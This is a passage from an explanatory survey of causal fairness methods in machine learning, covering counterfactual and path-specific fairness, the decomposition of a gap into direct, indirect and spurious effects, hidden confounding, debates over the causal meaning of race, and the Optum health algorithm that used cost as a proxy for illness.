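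As with proxies, the bank needs to know the protected attribute to remove its influence. The researchers give a similar example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that uses colour but not race will overcharge that group. In a linear model that includes both, the coefficient on race cancels the group's preference for red, leaving only the part that reflects aggression.

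A weaker rule would require only that changing everyone's group leaves the average prediction unchanged. Kusner and colleagues reject this rule because it would allow strong discrimination against half the population as long as the other half benefited equally.

The researchers tested their method on 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They assumed that race and sex affect all three. A model with every variable had a typical error of 0.873, and leaving out race and sex raised this to 0.894. One counterfactually fair model used only the parts of the earlier scores that race and sex did not predict, and had an error of 0.918. Another estimated each student's underlying knowledge and had an error of 0.929. The true loss of accuracy is hard to judge because the researchers believed that the first-year grades were biased too, so a fairer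 model's predictions should differ from them to some extent.

Counterfactual fairness can also forbid decisions that seem reasonable. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives the example of a severe visual impairment, which is a protected disability and makes driving harder. An insurer that considers a person's ability to drive violates counterfactual fairness, because that ability would be different without the impairment.

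### Separating fair paths from unfair ones

One solution is to prohibit only some of the attribute's effects. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect along particular paths in the graph. They imagine a construction firm where gender could influence hiring directly, or indirectly through either the number of children an applicant has or a strength test. They consider the direct effect and the effect through children unfair, but accept the effect through the strength test because the job is physically demanding.

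When only the direct path is unfair, the quantity to remove is

E[Y(1, W(0))] − E[Y(0, W(0))]

Here Y(1, W(0)) is the outcome if the protected attribute were 1 but the mediators W had the values they would have if the attribute were 0. For a female applicant, it is whether the firm would have hired a man with her qualifications. Nabi and Shpitser note that a US appeals court described employment discrimination in similar terms in 1996, asking whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

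Their method fits a prediction model while keeping the effect along the unfair paths within a chosen range. They tested it on records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They treated the influence of race through prior convictions as fair and its direct influence as unfair. In an ordinary model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. Keeping this figure between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced the model's accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while removing race from the model reduced it to 64.0%. But convictions partly reflect where police patrol, so the influence of race through prior convictions may also be unfair.

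If an unfair path runs through a mediator, Nabi and Shpitser's method replaces each person's value of the mediator with an average. In the lending example, a bank that considered the path through income unfair would ignore customers' actual incomes, so earning $2,000 more than expected would not help a customer. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) corrects the mediator instead. The bank would add $5,000 to each foreign national's income, as in the last row of the table above, so the customer would still benefit from the extra $2,000.

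*PC-Fairness* (2019) puts these causal definitions into one general formula. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the formula reduces to counterfactual fairness when every path counts as unfair and the analyst knows a person's group and other recorded features.

### Who decides which paths are fair

None of these methods can determine which paths are acceptable. Nabi and Shpitser call this a "domain specific issue" and point out that a strength test would be inappropriate for hiring accountants. In practice, whoever draws up the analysis decides, unless a law, court or regulator already has.

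In the Berkeley admissions example, Kusner and colleagues accept the path from gender through department choice because they regard the choice as the applicant's own, and Chiappa and Gillam also describe the path as fair. But anyone who agrees with Bickel and his colleagues that upbringing steered women's choices could call the path unfair and reach the opposite verdict from the same graph.

The employer's or lender's own role may also matter. A bank did not cause the discrimination in schools, but it may still have to justify relying on the effects of that discrimination. Such a justification resembles the business-necessity defence in disparate-impact cases.

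### Dividing a gap into three parts

A regulator may want to know how much of an existing gap comes from each source. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim published a way to calculate this in 2018. Plečko and Bareinboim later built it into their standard fairness model, a simplified graph that groups variables into a protected attribute X, confounders Z, mediators W and an outcome Y. Analysts do not need to specify the arrows among the confounders or among the mediators.

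The calculation uses averages of the form

L(a, b, c) = Σ E[Y | X = a, z, w] × P(w | X = b, z) × P(z | X = c)

where the sum runs over all values of z and w. In the lending example, L(a, b, c) is the average credit limit of imaginary customers whom the bank treats as members of group a. Their incomes follow the pattern of group b at each level of schooling, and their schooling follows the pattern of group c. Starting with citizens and changing one element at a time gives the three effects, if schooling is a confounder.

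| Bank treats them as | Pattern of incomes | Pattern of schooling | Average limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Citizens | Citizens | $22,000 | |
| Foreign nationals | Citizens | Citizens | $20,000 | −$2,000 (direct) |
| Foreign nationals | Foreign nationals | Citizens | $17,500 | −$2,500 (indirect) |
| Foreign nationals | Foreign nationals | Foreign nationals | $14,500 | −$3,000 (spurious) |

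The three changes add up to the full gap of −$7,500. The direct and indirect effects together, −$4,500, are the total effect of nationality.

The published formula needs care because it measures two of the effects in the opposite direction. With 0 for citizens and 1 for foreign nationals, it is

gap = direct effect (0→1) − indirect effect (1→0) − spurious effect (1→0)

The direct effect is still −$2,000. The other two effects compare citizens' patterns with foreign nationals', so they are +$2,500 and +$3,000. Subtracting them from the direct effect gives −2,000 − 2,500 − 3,000 = −$7,500. An analyst who added them instead would get +$3,500 and wrongly conclude that foreign nationals receive higher limits.

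In a linear model, reversing the direction only changes the sign, but in other models it can change the size too. Suppose the bank raised the limit by 50 cents for each dollar of a citizen's income but by only 30 cents for a foreign national's. Losing $5,000 of income would lower a citizen's limit by $2,500 and a foreign national's by $1,500. The size of the indirect effect therefore depends on which group's rule the analyst applies.

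The division also depends on the graph. If schooling is a mediator, the $3,000 that came from schooling moves from the spurious effect to the indirect effect.

| Role of schooling | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total effect of nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | −$2,000 | −$2,500 | −$3,000 | −$4,500 |
| Mediator | −$2,000 | −$5,500 | $0 | −$7,500 |

Chiappa and Gillam show that in a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of its coefficients. When schooling is a mediator, the indirect effect has three parts. Nationality lowers income, which costs 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. It also lowers schooling by two years, which costs 2 × 0.5 = 1 directly and 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 through income. The total is 5.5, or $5,500.

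### What an analyst has to assume

To estimate the three effects from records, an analyst must put each variable in the right category. The records must also include every important common cause of the attribute, mediators and outcome. If an unrecorded factor such as family wealth raises both income and credit limits, the estimated effect of income will include some of the effect of wealth. The data must also include members of both groups with similar confounders and mediators.

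Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals, so an analyst usually has to assume more, including equations like the ones for the bank. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not identify the right one. They recommend treating the equations as provisional. An analyst can avoid the equations only by using recorded variables that the attribute does not affect, and there are often few or none.

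When a hidden factor makes an effect impossible to calculate, Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring that factor, calculating a range for the effect, or studying a larger set of paths whose combined effect can be calculated. They object to deleting arrows from the causal graph just to make the effect calculable, since a decision that is fair in the altered graph may be unfair in reality. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) calculates ranges across all the graphs that fit both the data and expert knowledge. In the COMPAS data, it found that being African American had a positive spurious effect on risk scores.

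### Two analyses of the Adult income data

The choice of graph can also reverse the conclusion in real data. The Adult dataset, which researchers often use to test fairness methods, contains US census records on income. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that calculates the three effects and uses a language model to write a report explaining them. The user still has to specify which variables are confounders and which are mediators.

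The researchers first treated education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have an income of $50,000 a year or less. The direct effect accounted for about 16 of those points.

They then treated family relationship and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators. The gap was now 17.4 points, of which 16.8 were spurious. The direct effect of gender was −0.5 points, slightly in women's favour, and the mediators added 1.0 point to the gap. The total effect was therefore 0.5 points, and the researchers concluded that there was no substantial discrimination.

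That conclusion is doubtful because they classified family relationship as a confounder. In the original Adult data, this variable's values include "husband" and "wife", which depend on a person's sex, so it does not fit the definition of a confounder. The data also include almost no women recorded as husbands to compare with the men. Nabi and Shpitser, who analysed the same dataset, treated marital status, a closely related variable, as a mediator and the path through it as unfair.

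### Attention-deficit disorder and school results

*Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (Ai, 2026) applied the decomposition to a national survey of US students. The protected attribute was a diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The outcomes were students' grades in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and their science identity, or how strongly they saw themselves as science people. The table shows the gaps between students with and without a diagnosis, in standard deviations. Ai gives each part the sign of its contribution, so the parts add up to the gap, apart from rounding.

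| Outcome | Gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM grades | −0.670 | −0.424 | −0.102 | −0.144 |
| Science identity | −0.068 | −0.007 | −0.021 | −0.040 |

The confounders were race, sex, family socioeconomic status, and students' science identity and educational expectations in ninth grade. The mediators were three mathematics courses and science clubs. All three effects on grades were statistically significant, but none of the effects on science identity were.

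A sensitivity analysis suggested that the effect on grades was fairly robust. To reduce it to zero, an unmeasured confounder would have to explain at least 14.2% of the remaining variation in both diagnosis and grades. Among the recorded confounders, sex was the strongest predictor of diagnosis, explaining 1.7%, and socioeconomic status was the strongest predictor of grades, explaining 7.8%.

The large direct effect does not prove that schools discriminate. ADHD can itself make schoolwork harder, and "direct" here means only that the effect did not pass through the recorded courses and clubs. Ai suggests that it may include stigma, special education practices and other unmeasured mediators. Some of the spurious effect may also be indirect. Many children are diagnosed before ninth grade, so the diagnosis could already have lowered their educational expectations by then. Those expectations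 would then be a mediator, and a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders would not detect the mistake of treating them as a confounder.

### Extending the decomposition to generative models

An ordinary prediction model predicts one outcome from people's recorded characteristics. A language model that writes about an imaginary person can also make up that person's education, income and age. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extended the decomposition to such models by replacing real data with a model's output one step at a time.

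One experiment used a 2023 US survey of drug use. The model first predicted only whether each person smoked marijuana every month, given their real race, sex, age, education and income. Next, it received only race, sex and age, and wrote a short story that mentioned the person's education, income and marijuana use. A second language model extracted these details from the story. Finally, the first model generated all the characteristics itself. Plečko calculated the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race at each step and compared them with those in the survey. He did the same for race and diabetes, and for sex and income.

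He tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 70 billion parameters. Of the effects that disadvantaged the protected group in the real data, the models exaggerated 15% to 44% and reversed 7% to 44%, depending on the model. The results may not apply to the leading closed models, which he did not test because of the cost. They also depend on the graph he chose for each dataset.

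In the drug survey, belonging to a minority group had a direct effect of −3.8 percentage points on monthly marijuana use. When Google's Gemma 3 27B generated the values for education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect became +4.3 points. An organisation that used such a model to score people's risk could treat minority applicants as more likely to use drugs, when the survey indicates the opposite for people of the same age, sex, education and income. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B made the reverse error for diabetes, where the real direct effect of belonging to a minority was +5.7 points but became −1.8 points when the model generated all the data. This error could lead a health service to overlook minority patients at high risk.

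## 2019 onward: hidden confounders and the meaning of an effect of race

The causal definitions of 2017 and 2018 assume that an analyst has the correct causal graph, and that it makes sense to ask how a decision would differ if a person's race or sex were different. Critics dispute both assumptions, because the graph may omit a confounder and it may be impossible to change race or sex while keeping everything else the same.

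Both problems arise for an imaginary firm that interviews 48% of its white applicants and 32% of its Black applicants. Each file lists the applicant's name, university, school grades and skills test score.

### A fair score built on the wrong graph

Suppose the firm wants a counterfactually fair score, which would stay the same if an applicant's race were different. Its analysts assume that race affects grades, and that race and grades both affect test scores. They rate applicants only on what these effects don't explain, adding the points by which an applicant's grades exceed the average for their racial group to the points by which the test score exceeds what race and grades predict.

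White applicants average 70 for grades and 80 on the test, and Black applicants average 60 and 70. In the records, each extra point in grades goes with two extra test points among white applicants and one among Black applicants. A Black applicant with grades of 63 and a test score of 73 is 3 points above the Black average for grades, and her test score is exactly what her grades predict, so her rating is 3.

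But the analysts do not know that some white families paid for tutoring, which raised both grades and test scores. Without tutoring, each extra point in grades goes with only one extra test point in either group. If this applicant had been white, she would have had grades of 73 and a test score of 83. The firm's formula predicts a test score of 86 for a white applicant with those grades. Her rating would therefore have been 3 − 3 = 0, so the supposedly fair score depends on race.

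Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to measure how large the errors from hidden confounding could be when assessing counterfactual fairness. They represent hidden confounding as a correlation, p, between the unexplained parts of two variables, such as grades and test scores. The original model assumes that p is zero.

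1. Choose another value of p and refit the equations to the same data.
2. Use the new equations to calculate what each person's grades and test score would have been in the other group.
3. Put these values into the original scoring formula and square the change in the score.

The average of the squared changes is the model's "counterfactual unfairness". For the applicant above, the squared change is 9. The researchers usually cannot determine p from the data, so they calculate the unfairness for a range of values and leave experts to judge which values are plausible. With three or more variables, a computer searches for the set of correlations below a chosen limit that produces the highest unfairness.

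The researchers tried this on the law-student data that Kusner and colleagues had used and on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. In both datasets, unfairness jumped at small values of p and then changed little until the correlation was extreme. They suspect the jump in the law-student data came from small errors in the model.

The fair model's unfairness always stayed below that of two ordinary models, one that used race and one that did not. But the scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored the ordinary models by how far their predictions were from the fair model's. The method also ignores hidden factors that affect both race and another variable.

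### Ranges for direct, indirect and spurious effects

In *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (2023), Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel allow for hidden factors linked to race and calculate upper and lower limits for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They describe the strength of hidden confounding with a number, Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1.5, then among people with the same recorded confounders, knowing the hidden factor could multiply or divide the odds of belonging to a group by at most 1.5.

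Without hidden confounding, the total effect of being Black is to lower the chance of an interview at the firm by 16 percentage points. But the region where applicants grew up may be linked to both their race and their choice of university. If white applicants had been Black, their interview rate might therefore have differed from 32%. With Γ at 1.5, it could have been anywhere from 21% (32 ÷ 1.5) to 48% (32 × 1.5).

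| Γ | White applicants' interview rate if they had been Black | Effect of being Black, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | −16 |
| 1.2 | 27% to 38% | −21 to −10 |
| 1.5 | 21% to 48% | −27 to 0 |
| 2 | 16% to 64% | −32 to +16 |

A hidden factor with a strength of 1.5 could therefore explain the whole gap. Analysts can judge whether a factor that strong is plausible by comparing it with recorded factors, as Ai did in the ADHD study.

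Schröder and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict accurately while keeping the worst-case value of each effect close to zero. They compared it with two other models on simulated data that contained a hidden confounder. The table shows the average limits over five runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 to 14 | −25 to −14 |
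| Trained to be fair, assuming no hidden confounder | 5 to 6 | −4 to −2 |
| Trained to be fair in the worst case | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 |

So a model trained to have no direct effect could still have a direct effect of about 6 points, though this varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

The researchers then predicted prison sentences for drug offenders, using a US survey of prisoners. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the similar predictions do not prove that the worst-case model made the right correction. The guarantee also fails if the real confounding is stronger than the chosen Γ.

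### A range for reoffending scores

The partial-identification method of Rho and colleagues covers all the graphs that fit the data and expert knowledge, and it does not require a value for Γ. For each graph, the method generates thousands of models of the hidden factors that could have produced the data and calculates the effect in each. The researchers then report the range that contains 95% of the results. The hidden factors could take any form, but the researchers prove that a limited number of categories can represent them all. For four yes-or-no variables, 17 categories are enough.

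They applied the method to COMPAS, counting scores above 5 out of 10 as high. The table shows how three changes would affect the chance of a high score.

| Change | Type of effect | 95% range, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From any other race to African American | Spurious | +23 to +28 |
| From under 30 to over 30 | Direct | −24 to 0 |
| From female to male | Indirect | −6 to +17 |

The range for race is narrow because the researchers used a single graph, with no path from race to the score, either direct or through criminal records. The whole observed 25-point gap therefore had to be spurious. COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race by Kusner and colleagues' definition, although African American defendants were much more likely to get high scores. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap may still be unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's postcode and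 use it to discriminate.

However, Rho and colleagues also describe how a judge's racial bias could affect a defendant's criminal record. If it does, part of the 25 points is an indirect effect and COMPAS may fail the test. The firm's analysts could reach a similarly convenient conclusion by attributing the whole link between race and university to the region where applicants grew up.

### Whether race can change on its own

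Even researchers who report a range assume that there is a definite effect to estimate. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects that assumption. Most earlier critics had objected that researchers cannot change a person's race in an experiment, but her objection concerns what race is. She argues that to compare two people who are identical except for race, a researcher has to reduce race to outward signs such as skin colour. She considers race a social category, which consists partly of the meanings and practices that a society attaches to it.

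Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that people who call an action discriminatory both describe it and judge it, as they do when they call it cruel. On this view, a causal effect cannot establish discrimination without an account of the social practices that make up the racial category and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices.

Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a more technical argument in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues explain that this argument rests on modularity, the requirement that each variable in a causal model can be changed separately. Colour and shade are not modular, because turning a red object blue necessarily changes its shade, for example from crimson to cyan. The shade is part of what the colour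 is, so it would be a mistake to draw a causal arrow from colour to shade.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race and sex are related to many of their supposed effects in this way. Suppose the firm's applicants come from two universities, and most of the white applicants attended Northern while most of the Black applicants attended Southern. If going to Southern is part of what being Black means in this society, it is not an effect of race, and an analyst should not draw an arrow between race and university. Changing an applicant's race while keeping the Southern degree would also change what the degree means to an employer.

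The same problem arises for sex. Mossé and colleagues imagine a man and a woman who attend job interviews with similar résumés, both wearing skirts and make-up. Only their sex differs, but the employer sees a conventional woman and an unconventional man. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer who had fired a gay man. The majority held his attraction to men constant and compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, so they found sex discrimination. The dissenters held his attraction to the same sex constant and compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, so they found none.

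### Perceived race and separate elements

One reply is to study how decision-makers respond to the race they perceive. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, argue that this makes the causal question coherent and clarifies when the treatment begins. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner argues that treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic. Applicants at the firm chose their universities before the manager saw their names, so an analyst can hold university constant, as Gaebler and colleagues did with the contents of police reports.

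Experiments with résumés can measure this effect directly. Mossé and colleagues describe a 2004 study in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more interview calls than comparable résumés with Black-sounding names.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, reply that perceptions of race are bound up with perceptions of other things. They consider a prosecutor reading about an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A Black suspect there is "expected" and a white suspect is "unexpected", so the same address gives a different impression depending on the suspect's race. The dispute matters in practice because, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note, researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. Studies that do so could therefore support or discredit legal claims.

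Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose splitting race into elements such as skin colour, names and neighbourhood, and studying them separately. Researchers can change one racial cue at a time, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element. The firm would then measure the effect of a name separately from the effect of a university. Both effects are well defined, but neither is the effect of race as a whole.

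### Race described at two levels

Mossé and colleagues try to preserve an overall effect of race without violating modularity. They use two causal models, one with a single variable for race and another with the characteristics that make it up, such as appearance, ancestry, name and education. A rule called an alignment specifies which combinations of characteristics count as which race. Changing race in the first model then means changing the characteristics in the second. No arrow runs from race to its parts, so race and its parts need not be separate causes in either model.

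An effect of race is well defined only if different ways of making the same change in race have about the same effect, a condition called causal consistency. For example, a bird trained to peck at anything red responds in the same way to crimson and scarlet, so "red" is a good summary of what causes the pecking.

The firm's manager fails this test. Suppose he interviews 60% of Northern graduates and 20% of Southern graduates and ignores everything else in the file. Changing the name from Greg to Jamal has no effect, but changing the university from Northern to Southern lowers the chance of an interview by 40 percentage points. If both changes count as changes in race, no single number summarises the effect of race.

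Mossé and colleagues leave it to further research to determine whether race is consistent enough to be a useful cause in real data. They say that even if it is, analysts still need a moral argument about which people deserve similar treatment. Their framework makes the disagreement more precise, but it cannot determine which characteristics belong to race.

### Choosing which effect to measure

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects an assumption shared by many defenders and critics of causal methods, that an effect of race must hold all else equal. He defines a family of effects, all based on how the same decision-makers would respond to different files. If y is the interview rate for a file with a given race and a given set of other details, v, the two extremes are

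all-else-equal effect = Σ [y(Black, v) − y(white, v)] × ρ(v)

within-race effect = Σ y(Black, v) × q_B(v) − Σ y(white, v) × q_W(v)

The all-else-equal effect uses the same mix of details, ρ, for both races, while the within-race effect uses each race's own mix, q_B or q_W. A mixed effect holds some details equal and lets others differ.

The firm's applicants differ in both their test results and their universities.

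| | Passed the test | Northern graduates among those who passed | Northern graduates among the rest | Northern graduates overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Black applicants | 25% | 60% | 20% | 30% |

The manager treats identical files identically, so the all-else-equal effect is zero. The within-race effect is −16 points, the full gap between 32% and 48%. To calculate a mixed effect, an analyst could assume that half of each group passed the test but leave the universities as they are in the table. Northern graduates would then make up 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants, giving interview rates of 44% and 36%, an effect of −8 points.

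Leavitt argues that researchers often confuse choosing which effect to estimate with removing confounding. If managers who rarely interview anyone receive most of the Black applicants' files, the comparison is confounded. Assigning files to managers at random solves this problem, even if Southern degrees are more common in the Black applicants' files. As long as every relevant combination of race and university appears, the analyst can reweight the results to estimate any effect in the family.

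He showed this with an experiment in which Hispanic adults in the United States rated an Anglo or Hispanic political candidate who spoke some Spanish. On a scale from 0 to 1, both candidates averaged 0.49 with an American accent. With a native accent, the Anglo candidate averaged 0.63 and the Hispanic candidate 0.62. The all-else-equal effect of being Hispanic was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

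Among real congressional candidates who advertised in Spanish, 96% of Anglos had an American accent and 83% of Hispanics had a native accent. Using these proportions, Leavitt found a within-race effect of 0.10, which he interprets as a preference for Hispanic candidates as they typically campaign. The ratings are also consistent with voters liking native-sounding Spanish and being indifferent to a candidate's ethnicity. The two interpretations differ on whether the accent is part of being Hispanic, which cannot be determined from the experiment.

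The same data support Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point about perception. When the Anglo candidate spoke only English, 8% of respondents thought he was Hispanic, compared with 35% when he used native-accented Spanish. An experiment that varies only one cue may therefore change how people perceive the others.

### What the firm should change

Some practical conclusions hold whichever effect the firm chooses. Hiding names would achieve nothing, because the manager already ignores them. If he did favour white-sounding names for otherwise identical files, all three effects would reflect this. In a disparate-impact case, the firm would have to justify his preference for Northern graduates, whether or not university counts as part of race.

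Other conclusions depend on the choice. Suppose the firm considers telling the manager to ignore applicants' universities and to interview 60% of those who passed the test and 20% of those who did not.

| Effect of being Black, in points | Selection by university | Selection by test |
|---|---|---|
| All else equal | 0 | 0 |
| Test results equal, universities as they are | −8 | 0 |
| Within race | −16 | −20 |

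Someone who cares only about how identical files are treated will see no difference between the rules. Someone who accepts test results as a fair basis for selection will prefer the new rule, because it removes the gap between equally qualified applicants. Someone who thinks unequal test results are part of the racial disadvantage will consider the new rule worse. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, we could not use these numbers to decide between the rules without a moral argument about what employers owe applicants.

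Hidden confounders remain a problem whichever effect the firm chooses. Leavitt's method relies on random assignment, and he leaves its extension to observational data for later research. If the firm has only its past decisions to study, it still needs a sensitivity analysis.

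## 2019: a health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A model can harm a racial group without using race if its designers choose the wrong outcome to predict. A well-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum.

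Health systems used the algorithm's scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, US organisations apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All the patients had insurance. Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

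### Equal costs, unequal illness

The algorithm used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and past costs, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

| | Black patients | White patients |
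|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was well calibrated for cost: Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Because cost was the proxy label for illness, checking the scores against cost could not reveal the label bias.

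A count of conditions leaves out illnesses that nobody tested for, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research links to 30% higher mortality.

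### Why the same illness costs less

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Suppose a health system spends $2,500 per condition on white patients and $2,000 on Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each cost $10,000, so an algorithm that predicted cost correctly would give them the same score.

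Average spending did not reveal this problem. Black patients cost more on average than white patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, because they were sicker. They averaged 1.9 active conditions, compared with 1.2.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of explanation. Poverty can keep even insured people from getting care, for example because they lack transport, childcare or time off work. Race can also affect care more directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of doctors. In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

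The types of spending fit these explanations. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The study does not measure how much each cause contributed. Whichever cause dominates, low spending makes a sick patient look healthy to the algorithm's users.

### How the simulation reached 46.5%

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To estimate what this share would be without the bias, the researchers simulated swapping a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next pair was equally ill.

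Suppose a programme has five places. Four go to white patients with 1, 2, 4 and 6 conditions, and one goes to a Black patient with 6. Three Black patients just below the cut-off have 5, 4 and 4 conditions. The patient with 5 replaces the one with 1, and a patient with 4 replaces the one with 2. The next two patients to compare have 4 conditions each, so the swaps end. The Black share has risen from 20% to 60%.

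In the hospital's data, the swaps raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is a useful measure of the bias, but it probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve. The simulation used patients' actual conditions in the year being predicted, which no algorithm could know in advance. It also never gave a place to a white patient below the cut-off, however sick.

### Changing the label

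The researchers then trained three new models on the same kinds of inputs, again without race, to predict different outcomes. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk under each model.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all chronic conditions |
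|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The group selected for illness accounted for less of the spending that a programme might hope to reduce, so predicting cost was a defensible choice for a programme meant to save money. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent medical emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

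Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted conditions from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because cost was only one of the things that programmes were meant to consider. According to another report in the database, New York regulators sent the company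 a letter telling it to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings.

More recent work supports changing the label. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) sorted patients by medical history, without using race or sex, to find where predictions of illness were inaccurate. A model trained on cost made errors for the same kinds of patients as the commercial score. Training on the number of conditions rather than cost narrowed the gap between Black and white patients by 0.47 conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tested a measure that could help developers choose a label in advance, based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed significantly between Black and white patients when the label was cost, but not when the label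 was chronic conditions.

An auditor still needs some measure of illness that does not share the label's faults. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical models before hospitals use them, sets three conditions for such a measure:

- It does not depend on the training label or on anything used to construct that label.
- A clinician could defend it as a measure of need, as opposed to use of services.
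- It comes from outside the data that feed the model.

Nurses' ratings of how sick patients are can serve as a measure of illness. A count of diagnoses from insurance claims is a weaker measure because it misses illness in patients who are not tested enough. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness than white patients with the same score, the true gap in the number of conditions was even larger than one.

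### The sickest patients may not benefit most

Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems want to enrol the patients whom the programme will help most. Even a perfect measure of illness would not identify these patients, because the benefit depends on what would happen to the same patient with and without the programme. Health systems avoid this causal question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

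Suppose the programme would lower a very sick patient's risk of an emergency admission from 60% to 55%, and a moderately sick patient's risk from 40% to 20%. A model that predicts illness would rank the very sick patient first, even though enrolling moderately sick patients like this one instead would prevent four times as many admissions.

The study does not test the assumption. It shows that the algorithm ranked Black patients too low for their level of illness, but it does not measure how much their health suffered as a result. Liu and colleagues note that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems. To learn who benefits, a hospital could offer some places at random and compare the results for different kinds of patients.

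### When extra information makes predictions worse

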